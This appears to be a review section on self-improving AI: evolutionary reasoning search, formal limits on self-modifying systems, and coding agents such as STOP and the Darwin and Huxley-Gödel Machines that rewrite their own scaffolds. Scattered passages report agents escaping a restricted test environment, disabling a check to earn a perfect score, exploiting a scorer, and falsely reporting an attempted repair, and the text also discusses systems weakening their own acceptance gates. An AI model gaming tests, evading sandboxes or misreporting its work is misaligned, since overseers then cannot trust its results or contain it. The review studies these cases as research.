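- *Combination* (10 percent) takes two attempts with the same beginning and puts their different continuations one after the other.
- *Crossover* (7.5 percent) joins the first part of one attempt to the last part of another.
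- *Translocation* (7.5 percent) replaces one step with a step from another attempt.
- *Deletion* (5 percent) removes a step from the middle.

The "bidirectional" part is a second search that works backward from the goal. The model splits the problem into sub-goals, each with its own checker, and an attempt earns credit for every sub-goal it meets. When choosing two parents, the program favors pairs that meet different sub-goals.

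In one example, the question was which record label the artist behind the album *Back to Bedlam* had. One attempt gave the wrong answer, Atlantic Records. Another found that both Atlantic and Custard Records were involved but still reached a wrong conclusion. Translocation moved the second attempt's finding into the first, and the resulting attempt gave the correct answer, Custard Records.

#### The argument about improbable answers

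Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical argument, as motivation rather than formal theory, that splicing should reach answers that ordinary sampling rarely finds. The argument concerns *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a text. Long texts sampled from a model nearly all have a total surprisal close to the average, just as a thousand coin tosses nearly always give about 500 heads. Xu and colleagues call the band around this average a shell, and attempts that the model simply extends almost always stay inside it.

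Suppose instead that someone cuts several independent attempts at the same positions and joins pieces from different ones. The model did not write the later piece to follow the earlier one, so it assigns the joined text a lower probability. If neighboring tokens (words or parts of words) share at least ρ units of information, then *m* joins raise the expected surprisal by at least *m*ρ. By this argument, a joined text of *T* tokens is guaranteed some chance of escaping a shell that extends ε per token on either side of the average once *m*ρ exceeds ε*T* + log 2.

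If ρ is 1, ε is 0.3 and the text has 1,000 tokens, this takes 301 joins. One crossover makes only one join, so the guarantee provides little information about a single crossover in a long attempt, although a join between pieces that depend strongly on their context could raise the surprisal by much more than ρ.

The argument also gives no guarantee for deletion or for combination, which moves text to new positions and changes the length. It covers crossover and translocation only when the pieces keep their original positions and come from independent, ordinary samples. As in the jump problem, the mathematics works for aligned parts, but the actual search can cut parents at different places. It also picks parents by score, so they are not independent, ordinary samples.

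A direct measurement supports the basic idea. Xu and colleagues sampled 4,000 attempts at mathematics problems from a model with 3 billion weights and defined the shell as the middle 80 percent by surprisal per token. Extending an attempt gave a result above the shell 10.2 percent of the time, compared with 33.0 percent for splicing two attempts and 27.3 percent for asking the model to rewrite the continuation using the other attempt's material. But nonsense is also improbable, and they point out that a surprising answer need not be correct.

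This is why the sub-goals matter. Suppose a solution has five independent parts and an attempt gets each one right with probability 0.1. Only about one attempt in 100,000 is fully correct, but about 46 attempts are enough for a 95 percent chance that each part is right in at least one of them. The remaining work is to recognize the correct parts and combine them. The checkers serve the same purpose as the list of blocks in Mitchell and colleagues' idealized algorithm, and the calculation, like that algorithm, assumes that the parts work together.

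#### Measured gains

Some experiments changed the model's weights by training it on attempts the search had found. One tested the model on questions that require facts from several documents. The comparison methods were GRPO, a common way to train a model on its own scored attempts, and Tree-GRPO, which finds those attempts by tree search.

| Percentage of questions answered correctly | 3-billion-weight model | 8-billion-weight model |
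|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| GRPO | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Tree-GRPO | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| Bidirectional evolutionary search | 7.0 | 10.4 |

The relative gains are large, but even the better model got about nine in ten questions wrong. GRPO made both models worse, probably because they learned to guess instead of searching. On the smaller model, each training step took 309 seconds with the new method, compared with 240 for Tree-GRPO and 64 for GRPO. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a model with 1 billion weights improved steadily with the new method and hardly at all with two standard methods.

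Other experiments did not change the weights and instead evolved programs for open geometry problems. The operators were instructions to the model, such as to combine the structure of one program with the parameter choices of another. One task was to fit 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Xu and colleagues added their method to ShinkaEvolve, an existing program for evolving code, and ran each version three times. The average sum rose from 2.478 to 2.623 with GPT-5 as the base model, from 2.558 to 2.617 with GLM-5.2, and from 2.458 to 2.565 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best run reached 2.632, just short of the human record of 2.634 that they list. The method also cost more, about $19 against $13 with GPT-5. On another geometry problem, its best result only tied with those of two rival programs.

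Recombination accounts for only part of these gains. On the logic puzzles, removing the four operators lowered accuracy, but the method still beat the standard training methods without them. Recombination also depends on the sub-goals to pick out useful candidates. Xu and colleagues remark that without the sub-goals, the search for better attempts would be random exploration. The method also needs an objective score, and they trained no model larger than 8 billion weights.

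People designed the operators and the rules for choosing parents, and both stay fixed, so the search does not improve its own way of searching. The training runs could still be partly recursive, because the model being trained also writes the attempts and sub-goals, and a better model might produce better material for the next round. The reported accuracies don't distinguish that effect from the ordinary benefit of more training.

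## Mathematical limits on systems that modify themselves

A self-modifying system could even change the rules of its own search, which makes it harder to know whether its changes help. Researchers have proved several limits on such systems. Some give conditions under which improvement would stall, but none rules out human-level reasoning.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest way to approve a change is to prove in advance that it will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that does this. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, and a *proof searcher* that looks for worthwhile rewrites. It can rewrite all of its own software, including the proof searcher.

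1. People choose a *utility function*, which defines success. A typical choice is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, *u* = E[*r*(now) + … + *r*(*T*)], where *r* is the reward at each time step and *T* is the last step. Searching for proofs uses up some of that life, so its cost counts too.
2. People write axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and whatever they know about the environment. The software can contain a full description of itself without circularity, just as some programs can print their own code.
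3. The proof searcher runs many small programs that build proofs from the axioms. They can add a line to a proof only by a valid step. They also propose a replacement program, called *switchprog*.
4. The searcher tries to prove a *target theorem*, which states that switching to *switchprog* at a time *t*₁ has higher utility than leaving the current software running.
5. If it finds a proof early enough, the machine waits until *t*₁ and hands control to *switchprog*.

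While the machine keeps its current software, it continues to search for better rewrites. If a rewrite would bring an expected reward of 100, but waiting for a better one would bring 120, the target theorem is false and the machine waits. Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes "globally optimal" in the sense that each one beats waiting, given the utility function and the axioms. The machine does not necessarily end up with the best possible program.

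The optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false, and if they misdescribe the environment, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite will help.

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a Gödel machine has to ignore some useful rewrites because it cannot prove they are useful. Time is a tighter limit. The initial search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best proof-building program would need, but the constant can be huge. If each instruction is drawn from ten equally likely options, a particular program of 30 instructions has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and the factor is about 10³⁰. Schmidhuber expects early rewrites to speed up the search. Yampolskiy groups the Gödel machine with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory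 but infeasible in practice.

To approve its own changes by proof, a coding agent would need axioms covering billions of weights and all the tasks it might meet, and would then have to prove that a new editing tool raises its expected success. Nobody knows how to write such axioms, so working agents test their changes instead. People also adopt most improvements by trying them out. The limit on what a system can prove therefore restricts only this way of approving changes, and human-level reasoning does not require overcoming it.

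### Trusting a successor

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe, and it considers building a successor with the same rule and axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recounts a 2013 analysis by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of sequences of such agents, in which each agent must prove that building the next one will achieve a goal. The first agent can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs the general principle that any action the axioms prove safe is in fact safe.

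Löb's theorem prevents the agent from proving that everything its axioms prove is true. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states the theorem for any statement φ and a set of axioms *T* that includes arithmetic: if *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ", then *T* proves φ. Let *T* be the agent's axioms and φ be "0 = 1". If the agent could prove that everything its axioms prove is true, it could prove "if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it could then prove 0 = 1, so its axioms would be inconsistent.

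A proof system can therefore trust itself only about statements it can already prove, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it. This limit defeats much of the purpose of building a successor, which was to find safe actions the agent had not found. The agent could prove that a successor with weaker axioms is reliable, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

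A Gödel machine has a similar problem if its new program keeps a proof searcher, because the value of that program depends on whether its future theorems will be true. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change is sound. Its partial solution lets a successor think but not act, which could mean limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) constructs two logics of knowledge and belief in which the obstacle does not arise. Another approach replaces proofs with estimates that the system can revise later. According to *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such estimates.

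*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds a related obstacle to verifying proposed changes and avoids it by allowing only finitely many proposals and limiting the evaluation of each. Coding agents do something similar when they run a few variants on a fixed set of tests. These agents don't require a proof that the successor is trustworthy, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop them, but they get no guarantee about untested tasks. People can't prove that their own reasoning is reliable either, so the theorem doesn't rule out human-level ability, though it does make safety harder to guarantee. How well a system can predict the effects of its own changes is a separate question, which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats as an "introspection threshold".

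### What a changing learner can still learn

Relying on tests creates a statistical problem, because a system that can change itself freely may eventually fit any test. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) worked out when such a system can still learn. This depends on *capacity*, or how many different patterns a class of models can fit. They measure capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the class can label in every possible way.

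In one example, a learner sorts points on a line into two groups according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative there. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in every possible way but not three, since it can't be positive at both ends and negative in the middle. Each extra degree allows one more change of sign, which raises the number of points the polynomial can label in every possible way by one. If the learner keeps adding degrees, by degree 99 it can match any labels on 100 training points, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will label new points correctly.

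A class of models is learnable if, whatever the data distribution, some fixed number of examples is enough to get close to the best model in the class with high probability. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if all the models the system could reach, taken together, have bounded capacity. Bounding each class separately is not enough, because infinitely many single-model classes, each with zero capacity, can together have infinite capacity. Much like a Gödel machine, the systems in their theory change only when they can prove an immediate rise in utility, so such a proof does not protect the ability to learn.

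Their *two-gate rule* keeps a system within the bound:

- The validation gate accepts a change only if the error on a separate set of examples falls by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which any allowed model's measured error is likely to differ from its true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. The factor of 2 is there because the old model may have looked worse than it is and the new one better.
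- The capacity gate requires the new models to belong to a family with a capacity of at most *K*, which someone has to choose before seeing the validation data.

With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 40 percent, the best model in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most 15 changes.

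The guarantee can require a very large number of tests, because ε is roughly √(*K*/*n*) for *n* validation examples. If a coding agent's scaffold can be any program of up to one megabyte, there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible scaffolds, so the capacity *K* could be as high as 8 million. Getting ε down to 5 percentage points would then take about 3 billion independent tasks. If the scaffold must instead be one of 1,000 variants listed in advance, *K* is at most 10, and a few thousand tasks are enough.

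For large neural networks, bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful. Capacity grows with the number of weights, so a model with billions of weights can have an error bound above 100 percent and still do well on new data. The theorem must hold even for the worst possible data, while real text and code are much more regular. Real systems also break the assumption that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, since an agent's actions affect which tasks it meets next.

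Any physical computer has finite memory, so the programs it can hold have bounded capacity. The same is true of a human brain, so human-level reasoning falls within what is learnable. Like Valiant's theory of evolvability, the theorem limits what a learner can guarantee, but a system may do better on particular problems.

The two-gate rule also works only if the system can't weaken the gates. A system that gains utility by accepting more changes may have a reason to weaken them. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to a gate to preserve the capacity bound. They do not claim to have fully solved this problem.

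### Gains that shrink

The two-gate rule eventually stops accepting changes because its family of models has a best member. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, apply similar reasoning to any agent that improves in rounds. In the first case of their *stationarity dichotomy*, quality has a fixed ceiling, so total gains can't exceed the distance to it and the gain per round must shrink to zero. For example, an agent that starts at 40 out of 100 can gain at most 60 points over any number of rounds. In the second case, every round gains at least some fixed positive amount, so quality eventually passes any ceiling.

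A third possibility is that the gains shrink toward zero but their total still grows without limit. The table compares two series that start with the same two gains.

| Rounds completed | Total if each gain is half the one before | Total if round *t* gains 1/*t* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.39 |

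The first total never reaches 2, while the second eventually passes any number. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are therefore wrong that a scaffold that expands while its gains shrink "still levels off". In the second series, the ratio *k* of each gain to the one before is always below 1 but approaches 1. The total grows very slowly, taking about 270 million rounds to reach 20. Improvement can thus continue without limit and never become an explosion, even though each gain is smaller than the last. The speed of improvement also depends on the time and effort each round takes, which is the subject of economic models of acceleration.

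A benchmark score can't follow the second series forever, because it can't exceed 100 percent. The assumption of a fixed ceiling therefore holds for nearly every published score, but it may not hold for the underlying ability. An open-ended measure, such as the length of the tasks an agent can finish, need not have a ceiling.

#### Frozen weights

The *frozen-weight corollary* applies to agents that rewrite only their scaffold. It assumes that rewriting the scaffold can bring new results within the agent's reach, for instance when the agent writes a testing script that lets it check repairs it could not check before. It also assumes that each set of weights has a ceiling that no scaffold the model could build would exceed. Under these assumptions, the agent levels off at or below this ceiling, and only a change to the weights or architecture can raise the ceiling.

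The conclusion depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that both are assumptions, not theorems. An agent might violate the second by writing a program that trains a new model, although one could count that as changing the weights. The corollary gives no way to calculate the ceiling, so a given model's ceiling could be above or below human level.

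Adding agents to a population does not by itself raise the ceiling. A program that picks the best answer from several agents can do no better than the best agent's ceiling, though it may get there sooner. A majority vote could do better if the agents failed on different tasks, but in an experiment with 30 agents built on related models, most failed on the same 23 of 55 tasks. These results concern choosing among finished answers, whereas recombining two agents' tools makes a new scaffold, which may have a higher ceiling than either parent.

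#### Data on repeated revision

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also report descriptive data, which don't test the corollary. In one experiment of 1,650 runs, a coding agent had four rounds to repair each of 55 real software faults. Half the runs used the model Claude Sonnet and half used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent could revise its repair, but its scaffold and weights stayed the same.

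The share of tests passed by the best repair so far rose by less each round. With Haiku, the average gain fell from 9.7 percentage points to 3.6 and then 3.3. With Sonnet, it fell from 15.6 to 6.8 and then 2.9. Part of the decline would occur even without a limit on ability, because the agent stopped work on a task once its repair passed. Solved tasks therefore added zeros to later averages, and the remaining tasks were harder. Three gains per model are also too few to show whether improvement levels off.

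The other data come from 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70 percent of the sessions with more than one commit (a saved set of changes), the amount of code changed tended to fall from commit to commit. But 9,395 sessions by human programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern. In those sessions, each commit changed roughly 0.86 times as much code as the previous one, compared with 0.77 in the AI-assisted sessions. Programmers often make large changes first and polish them later, so a decline within a session doesn't show that anyone has reached a limit.

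A better test would keep the model fixed, give it increasingly capable scaffolds, and check whether it can solve tasks that it previously could not solve even in many attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe this experiment but did not run it.

### What no program can compute

Some problems can't be solved by any program, however good its scaffold or weights. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a program can't become able to solve it by rewriting itself, even if it also rewrites its improver. An ordinary program can simulate the entire process, including every rewrite, so if the self-modifying system could solve the halting problem, the ordinary program could too, which is impossible.

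An outside source of answers could extend what a system can compute, but only if no program could compute those answers. A fixed file of training data or weights can't do this, because a programmer could have included it in the original program.

Chen and colleagues argue that a result of this kind rules out the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. Such a limit would matter for human-level reasoning only if people could solve problems that no program can, and nobody has shown that they can. If a computer could in principle simulate a brain, human-level reasoning is within the limit.

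The theory also allows unlimited time and memory, which no real system has, so it has little to do with practical progress. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers to a solvable problem. The agent can quickly answer an ever-growing range of questions, although it never solves anything that was unsolvable before.

Another of Lu's results is closer to the problem of testing variants. Suppose an unknown rule looks at some of the last three binary digits of a number and returns 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are ones, and 0 otherwise. An agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit, one using the last two digits and the other using only the third from last, but they give different answers for 1. Asking about 1 instead of 6 would have identified the rule. Lu proves that no program can always find a sufficient set of questions when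 the possible rules are arbitrary programs. Passing tests can therefore leave doubt even about a simple rule, although people can often work out good tests when they know how the possible rules are structured.

Lu also ran a small simulation in which a learner could revise how it chose questions. After the kinds of inputs it met changed, the learner had settled the answers for 50 percent of inputs on average during learning, compared with 9 percent for a version that could not revise itself. A standard method that always picked the most informative question reached 53 percent with much less computation.

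### Training on one's own output

Systems that change their weights often learn from text that they or their predecessors wrote. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) ask whether such training alone can lead to improvement. Suppose a model with output distribution *Q* generates text, and a successor with distribution *R* learns to imitate it. The successor's expected loss is H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*). The first term, the entropy of *Q*, is fixed. The second measures how much *R* differs from *Q* and is zero when they are the same. The successor therefore minimizes its loss by copying *Q* exactly, so imitation provides no direction for improvement.

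Real successors learn from a finite sample, so rare outputs can disappear by chance. In a simple model where each generation copies the frequencies in *N* samples, the probability that two random outputs differ falls on average by a fraction 1/*N* of its value per generation. With 1,000 samples, it averages about 37 percent of its original value after 1,000 generations. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes that this kind of degradation, called *model collapse*, would affect even a system that understood itself perfectly.

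Outside data can prevent the decline even if its share shrinks toward zero. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the previous one and an accurate outside source. If the outside share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 updates, and the error continues toward zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half the original error remains forever. As with the two series of gains, the outcome depends on whether the shares add up to a finite total. Chen and colleagues summarize the argument as requiring an outside signal that never vanishes, but in the current version Zenil and colleagues reject a minimum share as too strong a requirement.

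The outside signal can come from rules or tests instead of data written by people. A chess program can learn from games against itself because the rules determine who won, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof however confident the model is. A coding agent that keeps only changes that pass independent tests also has an outside signal, so the argument about pure imitation doesn't apply to it. Zenil and colleagues think broad self-improvement requires building and testing explicit programs, equations or causal models. They accept that neural networks can do this and that recent systems such as Fable and Astra already do some of it.

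Another limit is that processing data can't add information about the world that the data and background knowledge did not contain, though it can make existing information usable. If one of 1,024 boxes contains a prize, the contents of all the boxes determine its location, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has opened half the boxes has gained 5.5 bits on average, and opening more yields the rest. People are subject to the same limit, so it can't by itself put human-level reasoning out of reach. But a system that starts below human level and gets no outside signal could still stall below that level.

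Broad self-improvement is harder than learning chess because the tests may have to change along with the system. Chess has a fixed winning condition, but a system learning to do science has to choose what to measure and which experiments could prove it wrong. If the same model proposes a change, writes the test and judges the result, its score may rise only because its proposals, tests and judgments have become more consistent with one another.

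## Experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own programs

Tests can provide an external check on whether a program works. Researchers have used this check to let coding agents edit their own scaffolds, keep the versions that pass more tests, and edit those versions in turn. In the experiments in this section, the base model's weights stay the same.

### STOP, an improver applied to itself

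In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program called an improver. Given another program and a way to score it, the improver asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on its own code, scoring each new improver by how much it improved solutions to a test problem, which was to learn a parity rule on ten bits from examples with some wrong labels. Average accuracy on new instances rose over the first three rounds with GPT-4 as the base model, but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. An improver developed on parity also beat the original on five other problems, raising the score on one logic problem from 21 to 75 percent. But Zelikman and colleagues caution that an improver can get better at the test problem without getting better at improving itself.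 They don't call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same.

GPT-4 proposed several standard search methods for its improvers, including genetic algorithms. Many of the genetic algorithms mutated random characters of code, which almost never works, but some had the language model do the mutation and crossover. GPT-4 also wrote code that bypassed a restricted test environment in 0.42 percent of 10,000 attempts to improve the first improver, and an explicit warning did not lower the rate. One improver returned its answers in a format the scoring code didn't expect, and the code scored its accuracy at over 1,000 percent.

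### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test, and the single machine with a growing archive of agents. Their first agent was deliberately simple. It had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source Python projects, each round worked as follows:

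1. The search program picks a parent from the archive. An agent with score *s* and *c* working children has a weight of σ(10(*s* − 0.5))/(1 + *c*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that scores 50 percent and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050. That is about the same as the weight of an agent that scores 20 percent and has none, so weak agents still get a chance.
2. The program usually picks one of the tasks the parent failed, at random. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of its attempt, and the hidden tests with their results. It then proposes one improvement, which has to help with programming in general and not just with that task.
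3. The parent receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it can go on to 50 more. A child that solves over 40 percent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive goes on to a total of 200.
5. The archive keeps every child that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

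The agents can change how they write programs but not how the search works. The base model, o1's instructions, the benchmark, and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents stay fixed. Each child has only one parent, so the search uses mutation without recombination.

#### Results after 80 rounds

The best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0 percent of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. With 200 tasks, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so luck can't explain a gain of this size. The result roughly matched that of the best open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51.0 percent of the same tasks with the same base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

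A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the smaller set of tasks used during the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, a gain nearly a third smaller. Such a drop is common when a search picks the best of many imprecise scores, because the highest score often owes something to luck.

One change let the agent view selected lines of a file, and another let it replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. The agent also began to retry if its first repair was empty or changed only the tests. Later versions made several attempts at a task and used another call to a language model to pick the best one. Two changes in the best agent's line of descent, at rounds 4 and 56, lowered the score.

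Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench, percent solved | Polyglot search tasks, percent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

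The second row is the main evidence for recursion. In that version, agents change from generation to generation, but the first agent does all the editing, so improvements in programming can't improve later edits. It did 11 points worse on SWE-bench. Sakana AI, a company that took part in the work, concludes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that better performance on coding challenges means the system has also become better at improving itself. The paper itself lists this link as a key assumption. Sakana AI also reports that an agent in a separate experiment got a perfect score by disabling a check.

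Each SWE-bench figure comes from a single run, which weakens the comparison. Zhang and colleagues repeated only the full method, three times on Polyglot, where it averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. A full SWE-bench run also cost more, at about $22,000 over two weeks, compared with about $10,000 for a run with the first agent as the only editor. Both runs had the same number of rounds, but more of the full method's child agents worked, so testing them probably cost more.

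#### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

The agent evolved on SWE-bench also worked well with models not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the base model, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the tasks and the evolved agent 59.5 percent. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0 and 33.0 percent. In the original scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor, which suggests that the crude tools had limited it. Much of the gain may have come from improving those tools.

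The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It gained 16.5 points with o3-mini, the model used to score agents during the search, but only 1.3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count the two smaller gains as evidence of generality, but differences this small could easily be noise.

Each agent did better than the initial agent on the benchmark it was not evolved on. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, against 14.2 percent for the initial agent, and the agent evolved on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench, against 20.0 percent. A version evolved only on Python exercises also improved in other programming languages. The evolved tools are therefore useful beyond the tasks used to select them, though these tests cover only programming.

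### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine favors parents with high scores. SICA, a similar system, always edits the best agent it has found so far. Both methods are based on the assumption that agents good at programming will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's own score with the best score among its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was only 0.285 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA.

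An agent's score correlates only weakly with its descendants' scores, partly because the scores are noisy. An agent tested on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points. Fixing a fault in someone else's software may also take different skills from redesigning an agent. And a good change can lower the score at first and raise it only after a later edit builds on it. The weak correlation is still surprising, because a child inherits most of its parent's code, so a good agent could have high-scoring descendants even if none of its edits helped.

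#### Judging an agent by its descendants

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a *clade*. Wang and colleagues define an agent's *clade metaproductivity*, or CMP, as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(*a*) = E[max *U*(*a*′)]

Here *a*′ ranges over agent *a* and all its descendants in the final archive, and *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. The formula averages the best score from each possible future.

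This value isn't known in advance, so the search estimates it by pooling all test results from the clade so far. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 2 and 1 of 10. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its two children solve 6 and 7. The estimate is 30 percent (9/30) for A and 57 percent (17/30) for B. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as a parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine favors B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's choices are partly random, so agents with few results still have a chance of being chosen. The choices become less random as the budget runs out.

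The new method also separates creating agents from testing them. After each test, it can create a child or test any agent in the archive on one more task, so it can stop testing a bad child after a few failures and test a more promising one instead. It creates a child only if the number of agents is at most *N*⁰·⁶, where *N* is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 agents.

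The pooled estimate had a correlation of 0.778 with the best descendant's score on SWE-bench. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent's own results and those of the branch containing the best descendant. The 0.778 figure gives more weight to estimates based on more tests. With equal weights, the correlation falls to 0.512, compared with 0.406 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.444 for SICA, so the advantage is much smaller. On Polyglot, the advantage is large with either weighting. The pooled estimate also needs descendants, so it is of little use for a new agent that has none.

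#### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true CMP of every agent could act as a Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that a test's expected result doesn't depend on when it is run, that each self-modification uses one unit of a known budget, and that proofs use none of it.

A Gödel machine has to decide whether accepting a child will lead to a better final result than keeping the parent. In the theorem's setting, CMP is exactly the expected final result of each choice, so the system only has to compare two numbers, and the proof is short. The theorem shows why it makes sense to estimate CMP, but it gives no guarantee for a search that uses a pooled average instead of the true value. It also assumes that proofs take no computation, although the computation they require is what makes the original Gödel machine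 impractical.

#### Better agents for less computation

Wang and colleagues compared the three methods from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each. For SWE-bench, GPT-5 made the changes and the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks.

| Method | SWE-bench, percent solved | CPU-hours | Polyglot, percent solved | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
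| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The saving in computing time is clear, though some of it comes from creating and testing agents in parallel. The advantage in accuracy is unclear, because the difference between 56.7 and 53.3 percent is only two of the 60 SWE-bench tasks.

A larger run, which used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the agent's score with GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. The search had used the same tasks to choose the agent, so Wang and colleagues sought better evidence of a real gain by also testing it on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that were not in the first set. The gain there was smaller. The starting agent solved 34.8 percent of the tasks and the evolved agent 40.1 percent, a difference of 11 tasks.

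With GPT-5 as its base model, the agent solved 57.3 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The best officially checked agent designed by people, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, solved 56.7 percent. "Human-level" in the paper's title means that the search designed a scaffold about as good as the best human-designed one on this benchmark. This result falls far short of showing human-level reasoning.

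Wang and colleagues also describe one evolved agent as "self-motivated" because it makes several rounds of changes to itself when asked for one. In the code they print, however, the agent's new function for fixing errors only writes messages about what it would do, such as installing a missing module, and then reports that it has attempted an automatic repair.

### Do failures guide the edits?

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each edit starts from a task the parent agent failed. A rising score doesn't show that the system learns from these failures, because selection could produce the same rise by keeping whichever edits happen to help. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses the public logs to test whether an edit is more likely to repair the failure that prompted it than the parent's other failures. The paper calls this property *directedness*. The idea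 goes back to a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

The test works because the search picks the failed task at random. Suppose a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 5 of them. If the choice of task had no influence on the edit, the chance that the chosen task is among those 5 would be 5/40, or 12.5 percent. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of successes to expect if the edits were not directed at the chosen tasks.

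| Run | Edits | Repaired the failure that prompted them | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, full method | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, first agent edits | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
| SWE-bench, no archive | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, full method | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, first agent edits | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, no archive | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All runs | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

The edits repaired 8.3 percent of the failures that prompted them and 11.6 percent of the parents' other failures. The difference of −3.3 points has a 95 percent confidence interval of −8.2 to +2.0, so there is no sign that seeing a failure made its repair more likely, and no good evidence that it made repair less likely. If seeing a failure had raised the chance of repairing it by 8 points, the test would have detected this 89 percent of the time, but it could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

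Rong He also looked for signs that edits help with similar tasks, but found no detectable effect for tasks that shared a programming language or a software project.

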